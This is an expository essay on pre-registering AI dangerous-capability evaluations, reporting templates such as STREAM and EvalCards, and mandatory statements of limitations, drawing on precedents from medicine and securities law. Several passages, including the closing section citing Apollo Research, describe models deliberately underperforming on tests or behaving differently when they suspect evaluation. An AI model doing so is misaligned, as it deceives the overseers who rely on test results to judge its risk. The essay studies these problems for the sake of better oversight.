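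The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter the team sent them. The editors' refusals to correct the record suggest that a registry needs someone with the authority to act on a mismatch as well as someone to find it.

COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduced switching. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether the switches misled anyone, and some were probably harmless. But they could not have found the 365 additions without dated plans.

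Psychologists have tested a stronger version, the registered report. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers can request changes, and once they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96 percent reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of the registered reports.

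Some of that gap may come from who uses the format and what they use it to study. Chambers and Tzavella, who favor registered reports, point out that researchers with guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who were already careful. The journals' promise to publish also contributes, because it removes their usual preference for exciting results.

Pre-registration without that promise has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without a registered plan. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69 and 68 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the team had to identify hypotheses differently in the two groups, and researchers chose whether to register. The registered studies did have larger samples (a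 median of 216 people, against 116) and more often based the sample size on a calculation of how many people they needed.

The lesson for AI seems to be that a dated plan works best when an outsider reviews it first and the developer must publish the result either way. Letting developers file their own plans and decide later whether to mention the test would repeat the approach with the weaker record.

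A developer usually wants its dangerous capability evaluation to find nothing, and a small, sloppy test is the easiest way to get that result. Drug companies have the opposite incentive, because they want their trials to find an effect and a small, sloppy trial will often miss one. A plan that fixes the threshold but allows little effort to elicit the capability could therefore make things worse, because readers may trust a weak test more if it was registered. The plan's entries on the number of tasks and the elicitation budget deserve at least as much scrutiny as the threshold.

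### What the EU Code and SB 53 fix in advance

The EU Code's safety chapter and SB 53 both set requirements for a developer's overall framework, but neither requires the developer to register a plan for each test.

The EU is stricter about the thresholds themselves. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for each of the four risks the Code names. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier must add another. The developer must also include a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation or later gains in ability.

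A margin can greatly reduce the chance that a model passes because of a lucky run. Suppose the developer of the cyber benchmark will clear a model only if it scores below 48 percent, seven points under the alarm level. A model with a true score of 60 percent would then pass a single run about 0.1 percent of the time, and at least one of eight runs about 1 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for eight runs without the margin. The margin also causes more false alarms. A model with a true score of 50 percent, which is under the alarm level, would pass a single run only 31 percent of the time. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but gives no figure, and the margin offers no protection if the developer sets it after seeing the score.

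Developers in both regimes may change their frameworks. Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a changelog for every update, with a version number, the date, and an account of how and why the framework changed. Signatories must also assess the framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market and record any failures to follow it. In California, a large developer must comply with its own framework, which makes a breach punishable. If it makes a "material modification", *California SB 53* gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

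A hypothetical timeline shows a gap in these rules. On March 1 a developer's model averages 57 percent on the cyber benchmark. On March 3 the developer raises its alarm level from 55 to 60. On March 4 it releases the model, with a transparency report that correctly puts the score below the alarm level. The 30-day rule would let the developer wait until April 2 to publish the change and its reasons, after most of the report's readers would already have seen it.

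This developer might violate other parts of the law. Its framework has to describe how it makes updates, so a two-day change would break its own rules if it had promised a month of internal review, but the developer decides what those rules are.

In the EU, the AI Office would receive the new framework and its changelog within about a week, and could compare the dates. But the changelog doesn't have to say whether staff had already seen the score, and the public may never see the changelog. The Code also requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, but they are allowed to wait until the AI Office asks for that record before compiling it, which would make it much weaker evidence than a dated plan.

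Either regime could close most of this gap by adding a rule that a looser threshold applies only to models whose testing starts after the developer publishes that threshold. Stricter thresholds could apply immediately. The developer could still revise its framework, but could not loosen it for a model whose scores it already knows.

### When tests go out of date

One objection to fixing criteria in advance is that AI changes too fast for fixed tests. A plan written in January may specify a benchmark that a June model passes easily, or omit an ability that nobody expected. Righetti observed that developers already replace their tests as models pass them, but this doesn't show that any company loosened a threshold to release a particular model.

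Vaccaro proposes registering the changes as well. A plan can have stages, with a rule for moving from one to the next. In one of the template's examples, if the model gets fewer than 20 percent of the pilot questions right, the researchers give it more context; if it gets more than 90 percent right, they switch to harder questions from a backup set. The developer of the cyber benchmark could likewise hold back a second, harder set of tasks and state in advance which score would bring it into use. It could then report both scores, so that readers could judge whether the change improved the test or just suited the developer.

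Developers can't plan a test for every dangerous ability, and they shouldn't ignore one because it turned up outside the registered test. The Code requires signatories to do open-ended testing for this reason. Vaccaro would have researchers report such findings but label them as exploratory. For safety decisions, it makes sense to go further and let unplanned results increase concern about a model, but only planned results reduce it. This would produce some false alarms, since a team that looks in enough places will eventually find something that seems frightening. A registered follow-up test could settle those cases.

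### Hidden trial runs and sealed plans

A developer could also try a hundred setups in private, then register one that gives a low score as its plan. The test would mean very little, even though the timestamp would be genuine. Some economists have concluded that pre-registering AI experiments is pointless. Vaccaro quotes a 2023 paper by Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

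Vaccaro thinks the opposite, because cheap experiments make this kind of searching easier and so make a record of it more valuable. The template therefore has researchers report how many prompts they tried beforehand, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. They must also attest that they haven't begun collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can still lie, but they have to do so in a specific, dated statement.

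Lying about trial runs would be riskier for an AI developer than for a lone academic, because the developer's runs use company computers, which normally keep logs, and involve colleagues who know what happened. An auditor with access to the logs could count the runs. If no auditor has access, readers have to rely on the developer's word.

Today's reporting tools won't supply the missing history. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public system that gathers test results for more than 5,800 AI models. Its underlying framework covers pilot runs and commitments made before a test, but the system leaves these to separate pre-registration services. The team worried that evaluators would abandon a form with fields for information that had no published source. This choice is reasonable for a tool that collects existing reports, but somebody else has to build the registry.

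Publishing a plan in full also creates risks. A detailed biological test could help an attacker. If tasks appear online, they can end up in a later model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization rather than skill. A model that recognizes a test might also deliberately do badly on it, which the Code tells signatories to guard against.

Sealed registration avoids most of this. Researchers who submit registered reports can already file an approved plan under a temporary embargo, as Chambers and Tzavella describe. A developer could do something similar by publishing a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short string of characters computed from the file. The string reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing one comma in the plan would produce a different string. When the developer later shares the plan with an auditor or the public, they can check the file against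 the published hash to confirm that it is the original.

A serious weakness of sealing is that a developer could file several sealed plans with different thresholds and open only the one its model passed. To prevent this, the registry would need to number every plan, show how many each developer had filed for each model, and require a result or an explanation for each plan.

A regulator could hold the plans instead. The AI Office already receives Model Reports in confidence, so developers could submit test plans through the same secure channel. The office could then check whether the 55 percent in the report matched the figure in the plan, without the public learning how to build anything dangerous. Its staff would have to make these comparisons, however. Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial. At that rate, a Model Report with 40 tests would take between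 40 and 280 hours.

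## Do standard reporting templates make gaps in the evidence visible?

Templates make many gaps visible because they have a labeled space for each piece of evidence, so a developer that leaves something out also leaves a blank. Free-form prose hides the same omission, because "The model scored 54 percent on our cyber benchmark" reads smoothly without the number of tasks. On a form with a line marked "number of tasks", even a reader with no statistical training can see when the line is empty.

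A fixed layout should also make it faster to check a report against a pre-registered plan, because the threshold and the number of runs always appear in the same place.

### From model cards to STREAM

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, and it remains the most widely used template for describing AI models. It has space for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method. A developer can therefore complete a model card and still leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a bioweapons test.

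STREAM sets reporting criteria for one kind of evidence, benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then settled on 28 criteria in six groups and wrote a three-page fill-in template. They tried to avoid vague prompts that a developer could satisfy with an empty phrase. For example, a developer has to state whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than just "describe how you developed the test".

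A report earns 1 point if it meets all of a criterion's minimum requirements and all or most of its additional ones, 0.5 points if it meets only the minimum, and 0 if any part of the minimum is missing. For uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error, such as a 95 percent confidence interval. For full credit, the developer must also state how many times it ran the test and give the figures in text, a table or a clearly labeled graph.

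Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's creators published expert scores in their own paper and the developer leaves them out of its report, the developer gets no credit for them. Few readers will track down a separate paper to find out whether 69 percent is a high score.

STREAM distinguishes details that are too dangerous to publish from ordinary omissions. A developer loses no points for withholding such details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. In a sample test question, the developer can black out the name of the pathogen and the key steps, as long as the remaining text still shows how complex the task is.

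### The 54 percent sentence, field by field

McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, so we can try it on the fictional system card. Suppose the model solved 81 of the cyber benchmark's 150 tasks (54 percent) and refused 30. The table shows what an honest developer might have to write under each of the six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Fields include | The fictional developer's entry |
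|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, a sample task | "We raised the alarm level from 50 to 55 percent after seeing the score" |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of tasks, answer format, checks on the answer key | "150 tasks, written by our own staff; no outside review" |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | "Safeguards were on, and the model refused 30 tasks" |
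| Model performance | 3 | Average score, uncertainty, results under other conditions | "54 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 46 to 62, from one run" |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for having none | "We didn't test any human experts, for lack of time" |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, time to review results, disagreements | "Two testers asked for another month of work" |

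No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Six apply only when people or an AI model grade the answers, and the criteria for tests with a human baseline differ from those for tests without one. If a simple program scores the cyber tasks and there is no human baseline, 19 criteria apply. The original sentence might earn half a point for giving a score and half a point for linking it to an alarm level, for a total of 1 out of 19.

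The confidence interval does the most damage to the developer's claim. With 150 tasks the standard error is about 4 points, so the 95 percent interval is

54 ± 1.96 × 4, or about 46 to 62.

That range includes the alarm level, so "below our 55 percent alarm level" describes one run of the test rather than the model.

The refusals make the problem worse. The model solved 67.5 percent of the 120 tasks it attempted, with an interval of about 59 to 76, entirely above the alarm level. That figure could be too high if the refused tasks were harder than the others. But a reader can still work out that the score without refusals would have been between 54 percent, if the model had failed all 30 refused tasks, and 74 percent, if it had solved them all.

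*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89. If another model answers 87 correctly, there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.

### STREAM applied to three real reports

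Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared 23 criteria across the reports. At least one report partly met 16 of them, and 8 of those 16 were fully met somewhere. No single test came close to that combined total:

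| Report | Best-documented test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A company can hardly argue that a template field is impossible to fill in when a competitor has reported that information for almost the same test.

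Filling in missing information can also change what the results seem to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was better but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the virology test.

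A test's format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which a model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, so the easier version had apparently hidden real progress. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, but the report didn't explain how the format might affect the result.

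None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete description of the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, described a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without showing any questions, so readers couldn't tell whether it involved looking up facts or planning an attack. Security is a legitimate concern, but publishing one redacted question would reveal little sensitive information.

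Three people who had all helped write STREAM assigned these grades. They acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of the grades, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose companies that were already among the most open, and all three reports predate STREAM, so the grades can't show whether the standard improved anything.

### How to read a blank

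A blank on a form shows that information is missing but often doesn't show why. Dhar and colleagues ran into this problem with EvalCards, which are short summaries with fields for the languages and types of input tested, the benchmarks, scoring methods and prompts, the safety results, and any outside risk assessment. When they filled in cards for three models using public documents, they entered "N.A" wherever they couldn't find the information.

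The card for Gemini Flash 2.0 shows why making gaps visible can be valuable. Google's announcement described a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee, which might reassure a reader. On the card, the whole safety section is "N.A" because the announcement contained no concrete findings. For OLMo 2, an openly published model, Dhar and colleagues found only an average across six safety datasets, so a reader couldn't tell a problem with toxic language from one with bias, for example.

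But "N.A" could mean either that Google never ran a test or that it ran the test and kept the results private. Filling in the forms also introduced a new error. Dhar and colleagues often couldn't tell how the developers had prompted Gemini Flash 2.0 and Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, so they entered those scores under "alternative prompting". A reader who sees only the card could think the prompting method was known, when the accurate entry would have been "unknown".

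Evaluation Cards, the 2026 system that automatically collects published results for thousands of models, shows the same problem at a much larger scale. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained about 17 percent. Missing settings may help explain why three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

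Another of their headline figures is that the median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in, or 3 out of 28. This low median seems to reflect gaps in the collection at least as much as gaps in what the benchmarks' creators wrote, because the system gets much of this information from automatically generated summaries and had summaries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a summary were 93 percent complete and the rest 11 percent.

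Much of this ambiguity would disappear if developers filled in the forms themselves and had to choose between "not tested", "tested but withheld" and "doesn't apply". STREAM already works this way in places. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why, and one whose staff had no notable disagreements about the results has to say so. In a free-form report, the fictional developer could omit the two testers who wanted another month, but a field for disagreements would require it to either mention them or write something false.

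### What a checklist did for medical trials

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized medical trials, as a precedent for STREAM. A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues drew on 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It found that reports were more complete in journals that endorse CONSORT than in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant.

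The largest difference was in the reporting of allocation concealment, which keeps the staff who enroll patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, doctors can steer healthier patients toward the new drug. In endorsing journals, 45 percent of trial reports described concealment adequately, compared with 22 percent elsewhere.

That is a large improvement, but CONSORT may not account for all of it. Journals that endorse a checklist may already have had stricter editors, and many of the underlying evaluations had weaknesses. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half of the reports did not report this item adequately.

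Endorsing a reporting standard also does much less than enforcing it. Most of the trials that Goldacre and colleagues examined broke the CONSORT standard, even though the journals had endorsed it. A medical journal can refuse to publish an incomplete report, but an AI developer publishes its own system card, so nobody can reject an incomplete one unless a regulator or a major customer takes on that role.

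### The EU's form and California's list

The EU has an official form, but it is mainly useful for purposes other than showing gaps in the evidence. The Transparency Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories can use to compile the information they have promised to record. The European Commission explains that this chapter, unlike the safety chapter, is for all developers of general-purpose models. The form's first fields, reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, are for the developer's legal name, the model's name, and evidence of the model's authenticity. Results from dangerous capability evaluations belong in the separate Model Report.

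The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* does have one feature worth copying. Crosses next to each item show who is entitled to see it: the AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. Downstream providers should get their items without asking, but the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose. A blank in the authorities' items could therefore go unnoticed until the AI Office requests them, and the form doesn't include the public as an audience.

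California's SB 53, by contrast, makes developers publish their documents but specifies only their topics, not their format. One developer could comply with a detailed table of results and another with a few paragraphs, and a reader comparing them might not notice that the second never mentioned its safeguards. A short standard form attached to each transparency report would make that omission obvious without dictating which tests developers should run.

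Voluntary templates are spreading slowly. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark tests of language models, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ISED points evaluators to a report template from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and expects the use of such templates to grow.

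No major developer appears to have publicly adopted or extended STREAM in 2026, though some may use it as an internal checklist. Reuel and colleagues describe most earlier reporting formats as "proposals on paper". They attribute this to the extra work, because staff who have already written a system card are reluctant to fill out another form. McCaslin and colleagues expected this objection and argue that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to answer.

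### A complete form can describe a bad test

Suppose the developer of the cyber benchmark writes in the elicitation field that one engineer spent one afternoon on it with no tools, then lists the settings and reproduces every prompt in full. That entry would probably earn full credit under STREAM, even though the test it describes could easily miss a dangerous ability.

STREAM grades the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed. They warn against using the grades directly to judge whether a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues likewise warn that developers may use Evaluation Cards for "safetywashing" by presenting a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, when the score measures only how much they documented.

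A good argument for templates is that full documentation lets experts spot bad testing. An expert can recognize that "one engineer, one afternoon" describes limited effort, but "we used extensive elicitation" is too vague to criticize. This benefit depends on an expert reading the entry, and some readers, such as a hospital's purchasing department, may look only at the score.

Reuel and colleagues also tried to keep readers from mistaking thorough documentation for rigor. They explain the difference, and their system assigns no letter grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness. They concede that they can't fully prevent people from misreading the scores.

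The live version of their tool makes the concession look necessary. According to a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, each model's page has a "DOCUMENTED" badge at the top with a figure like "36%, 14 / 39 reported". The guide advises developers to treat a low number as "a backlog, not a verdict". That is sensible advice, but high numbers are more likely to mislead, because a badge reading 95 percent looks a lot like a safety rating.

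A total score also hides which fields are missing. STREAM applies 20 criteria to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. A developer could omit the safeguards in use and the elicitation methods, meet every other criterion, and still score 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. Readers of that report couldn't tell what a model's low score on the test meant.

Reed and colleagues reduce this problem by showing a separate grade for each criterion. Another option would be to withhold any overall score while an essential field is blank. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators and policy staff and recorded which missing items they considered "blocking" and which merely "enriching". Those answers offer a starting point for choosing the essential fields, though the choice would be contentious and developers would presumably concentrate on the chosen fields. ISED warns more generally that overly rigid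 reporting formats can encourage gaming.

Plain sentences may work better than percentages for readers without technical training. In the summary view of Evaluation Cards, a missing prompt appears as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed generally liked the tool, and one praised the time it saved, but their approval doesn't show that it helps readers draw better conclusions. Dhar and colleagues want studies that measure whether readers of a card can find the test conditions and recognize unsupported claims, and they acknowledge that their own format's usefulness is unproven.

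## Do mandatory statements of limitations change what readers conclude?

Mandatory statements of limitations can change what readers conclude if they explain what is wrong with a particular claim and how much it matters. General warnings seem to change very little. There don't appear to be any experiments on readers of AI risk documents, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, official statistics and finance.

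### Disclaimers, specific limits and lapse conditions

A disclaimer is a general warning that would be true of any model. Added to the fictional 54 percent sentence, it might look like this:

> The model scored 54 percent on our cyber benchmark, below our 55 percent alarm level, so it poses no serious cyber risk. Like all evaluations, ours has limitations and may not reflect real-world performance.

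A reader who takes the warning seriously still can't tell whether to trust the conclusion a little less or a lot less.

A specific limit names a weakness in the evidence for one claim and shows how far it could change that claim. The developer could take the figures from its STREAM entries for the 150-task benchmark and write:

> The model scored 54 percent on our cyber benchmark, but this doesn't show that it is below our 55 percent alarm level. The 95 percent interval runs from 46 to 62 percent. The model also refused 30 of the 150 tasks, and if it had solved them all, it would have scored 74 percent.

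With those facts on the page, the developer can hardly go on to write "so it poses no serious cyber risk".

A lapse condition is an event after which the conclusion no longer holds. The test plan for the cyber benchmark already includes one, which is met if an outside team averages 55 percent or more. If the developer repeats this condition in the system card, readers will know what to watch for after the release.

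Real documents mix these. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has examples of the first two. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but holds this judgment "with some uncertainty". At least in the summary, that is close to a disclaimer. The summary is much more specific about the limits of a test of running influence campaigns, in which a version without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classifies the result as inconclusive because the test appears too easy to show differences between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Both points seem fair, but here they weaken a worrying result. A reader should check whether a developer examines its reassuring results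 as critically.

Outside reviewers can state limits too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say at the top that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review for METR was "relatively lightweight". They add that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A reader can judge from this roughly how much to rely on the review.

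### Measure 7.2 and the gap in SB 53

Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires a signatory's Model Report to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks "would no longer hold".

Under other measures in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a signatory must update its report and carry out a full new risk assessment if one of those conditions occurs. If it then finds the risks unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by restricting or recalling the model. A signatory whose full report is late may send an interim report, which must also include the conditions. The AI Office should therefore know what would undermine the developer's conclusion before it sees the test results.

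A developer can't avoid updates by listing few conditions, because Measure 7.6 adds other triggers, including new tools or more computing power for the model, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the validity of the original tests. The Code also calls for developers to describe the limitations of each safety measure, such as that training a model on examples of bad behavior can make later bad behavior harder to identify.

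However, the Code doesn't require the conditions to be measurable. "If new information changes our assessment" is arguably a condition, but nobody could tell when it had been met. The AI Office could object to such wording, but customers probably couldn't, because they may see only the public summary.

The transparency-report provisions of *California SB 53* don't require a large developer to state the limits of its risk assessments or say what would change its conclusions. The nearest requirement is that the developer's standing framework describe any criteria that trigger an update to the framework, but those criteria concern the company's rules, not its conclusion about a particular model. The ban on misleading statements, which has a good-faith exception, might cover some overconfident conclusions, but only after readers have relied on them.

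### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

Barnett and Thiergart would go further than the Code. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend every assumption that connects a test result to a claim of safety. For a model that already exists, they identify three:

1. The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task.
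3. The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Forecasts about future models need versions of these assumptions and several more, seven in all by Barnett and Thiergart's count. Developers often plan to halt training when a model shows a "precursor" ability, an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. That plan works only if the precursor appears early enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice it and stop training. The developer must also track everything that makes its models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and use that to make accurate forecasts.

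Independent experts would review the justifications. Developers would also publish them, except where publication would be dangerous, such as by alerting attackers to a new method. If the list were missing or the experts found it inadequate, regulation could require development to stop.

The proposal is most practical when the risk is misuse by people. Testers can study what human attackers know and use fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training, which the public may not have. For harm that a model causes on its own, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify the assumptions. A model might find a route that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

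A statement of limitations can omit a problem its author hasn't noticed. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it later changed the rating to "low" because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If Anthropic had published a list of the systems it considered, an outsider might have asked about the missing one. But a list doesn't help with problems that neither its author nor its readers think of, and Anthropic concluded that other unknown issues of this kind were now more likely.

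The halting rule is the most contentious part. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers can't yet justify several of the assumptions, and a strict regulator who agreed would have to stop frontier development. Some people would welcome that, but legislatures that dropped mandatory audits are unlikely to adopt the rule. A weaker law could require developers to publish the list of assumptions without making release depend on it. Readers would still learn which assumptions a claim depends on, though developers would have less reason to write the justifications carefully.

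### Experiments on advisers and readers

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested what happens when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Students acting as estimators guessed the value of coins in jars seen briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, sent them suggestions. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for accuracy too, but paid others more if the estimator guessed high. Only some estimators learned about that conflict.

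| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made estimators more skeptical, so they went about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But advisers raised their suggestions by about $4, which more than offset the extra skepticism. As a result, estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount the advice and because the warning made them feel freer to mislead.

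Stating uncertainty seems to have milder effects. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a range, or with a statement that the true number could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

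This should reassure developers who fear that an honest margin of error will reduce readers' trust, but it is less encouraging for anyone who hopes a range will correct overconfidence. The researchers measured trust rather than decisions, and they tested official unemployment figures, which deserve trust. When a safety claim rests on weak evidence, readers' confidence in it ought to fall a lot.

The best evidence that a statement of limits can change decisions comes from medicine. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomized trials with about 450 US adults in total. The control groups saw real drug advertisements with the usual page of small print. For the other groups, the small print was replaced by a one-page table showing how people fared with and without the drug. In the trial of heartburn drugs, 68 percent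 of people who saw the table chose the better drug, compared with 31 percent of the controls. In the other trial, 72 percent of people who saw the table correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced risk, compared with 9 percent of the controls, most of whom overestimated its benefit at least tenfold.

Those tables gave readers facts about benefits and harms as well as limits. A later trial by Schwartz and Woloshin, *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), isolated the effect of a short warning. Nearly 3,000 adults chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. Of those who saw no warning, 59 percent chose the first drug. A warning that lowering cholesterol doesn't always improve health raised this to 71 percent. Adding direct advice about which drug to ask for made no further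 difference.

A benchmark score is an indirect measure of cyberattack risk, roughly as a cholesterol reading is an indirect measure of heart attack risk. When readers chose between drugs, a warning reduced the share who picked the less proven one from 41 percent to 29 percent, so most of those who needed the warning still chose that drug.

### What securities law learned about boilerplate

Since 1995, US public companies have had a strong incentive to write useful warnings. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act gives them a "safe harbor", or legal protection, when a forecast proves wrong. One way to qualify is to accompany the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. Congress made clear that boilerplate, stock language that could appear in any company's filing, would not be enough.

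Judges then had to decide what counts as meaningful:

- In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a lawsuit over missed forecasts. It couldn't yet tell whether Baxter had named the main risks it knew of, and noted that the warnings had stayed the same while the risks changed.
- In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), another appeals court found a warning about investment losses too vague to qualify. The company still won, because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that its managers knew the forecast was false.
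- In *In re Harman International Industries* (2015), a third court held that a warning isn't meaningful if it is misleading in light of what has already happened.

The *Harman* rule would suit AI risk documents well. A developer that has measured how often its model treats a prompt as a possible test shouldn't write only that models "may sometimes" do so.

The incentive also made companies list every risk they could think of. By 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission was requiring companies to add a short summary when the risk section of a filing ran past 15 pages, and to put generic risks at the end. Specific warnings do seem to be more useful to readers. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, 2016) measured how often companies' risk sections mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more to filings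 with more of these details, and analysts appeared better able to judge the companies' underlying risk. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply write better filings.

### Which findings carry over to AI documents

The securities evidence probably applies to expert readers, such as AI Office staff, insurers and safety researchers. Like financial analysts, they can use a detail such as "30 refusals" to make their own estimate. They also have some idea of which limitations to expect, so they may notice when one is missing.

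The drug trials are the better guide for hospital buyers, journalists and other lay readers. They suggest putting the limit next to the claim, in a sentence or a small table, and explaining why a good test result may not carry over to real use. Schwartz and Woloshin also found that 39 percent of their participants wrongly believed the US Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Readers of a Model Report could easily make a similar mistake and think the AI Office has approved the model.

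The drug results may be too optimistic a guide to system cards, for two reasons. Participants compared two drugs, whereas a reader of a system card usually has one model and no equivalent set of facts about another. The drug explanations were also written by researchers with nothing to sell, while an AI developer writes its own limitations. Cain and colleagues' experiment suggests that disclosure can affect how the person disclosing behaves, so staff who have added a paragraph of caveats might feel freer to write a confident conclusion. This is a guess, since the experiment had students play a coin-guessing game, and a system card will be read by thousands of critics.

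### When the model suspects a test

A developer might put a model in a simulated office, give it chances to cheat, and find that it rarely does. If the model worked out that the office was fake, the result may only show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognize tests could look harmless in evaluations and behave differently afterwards.

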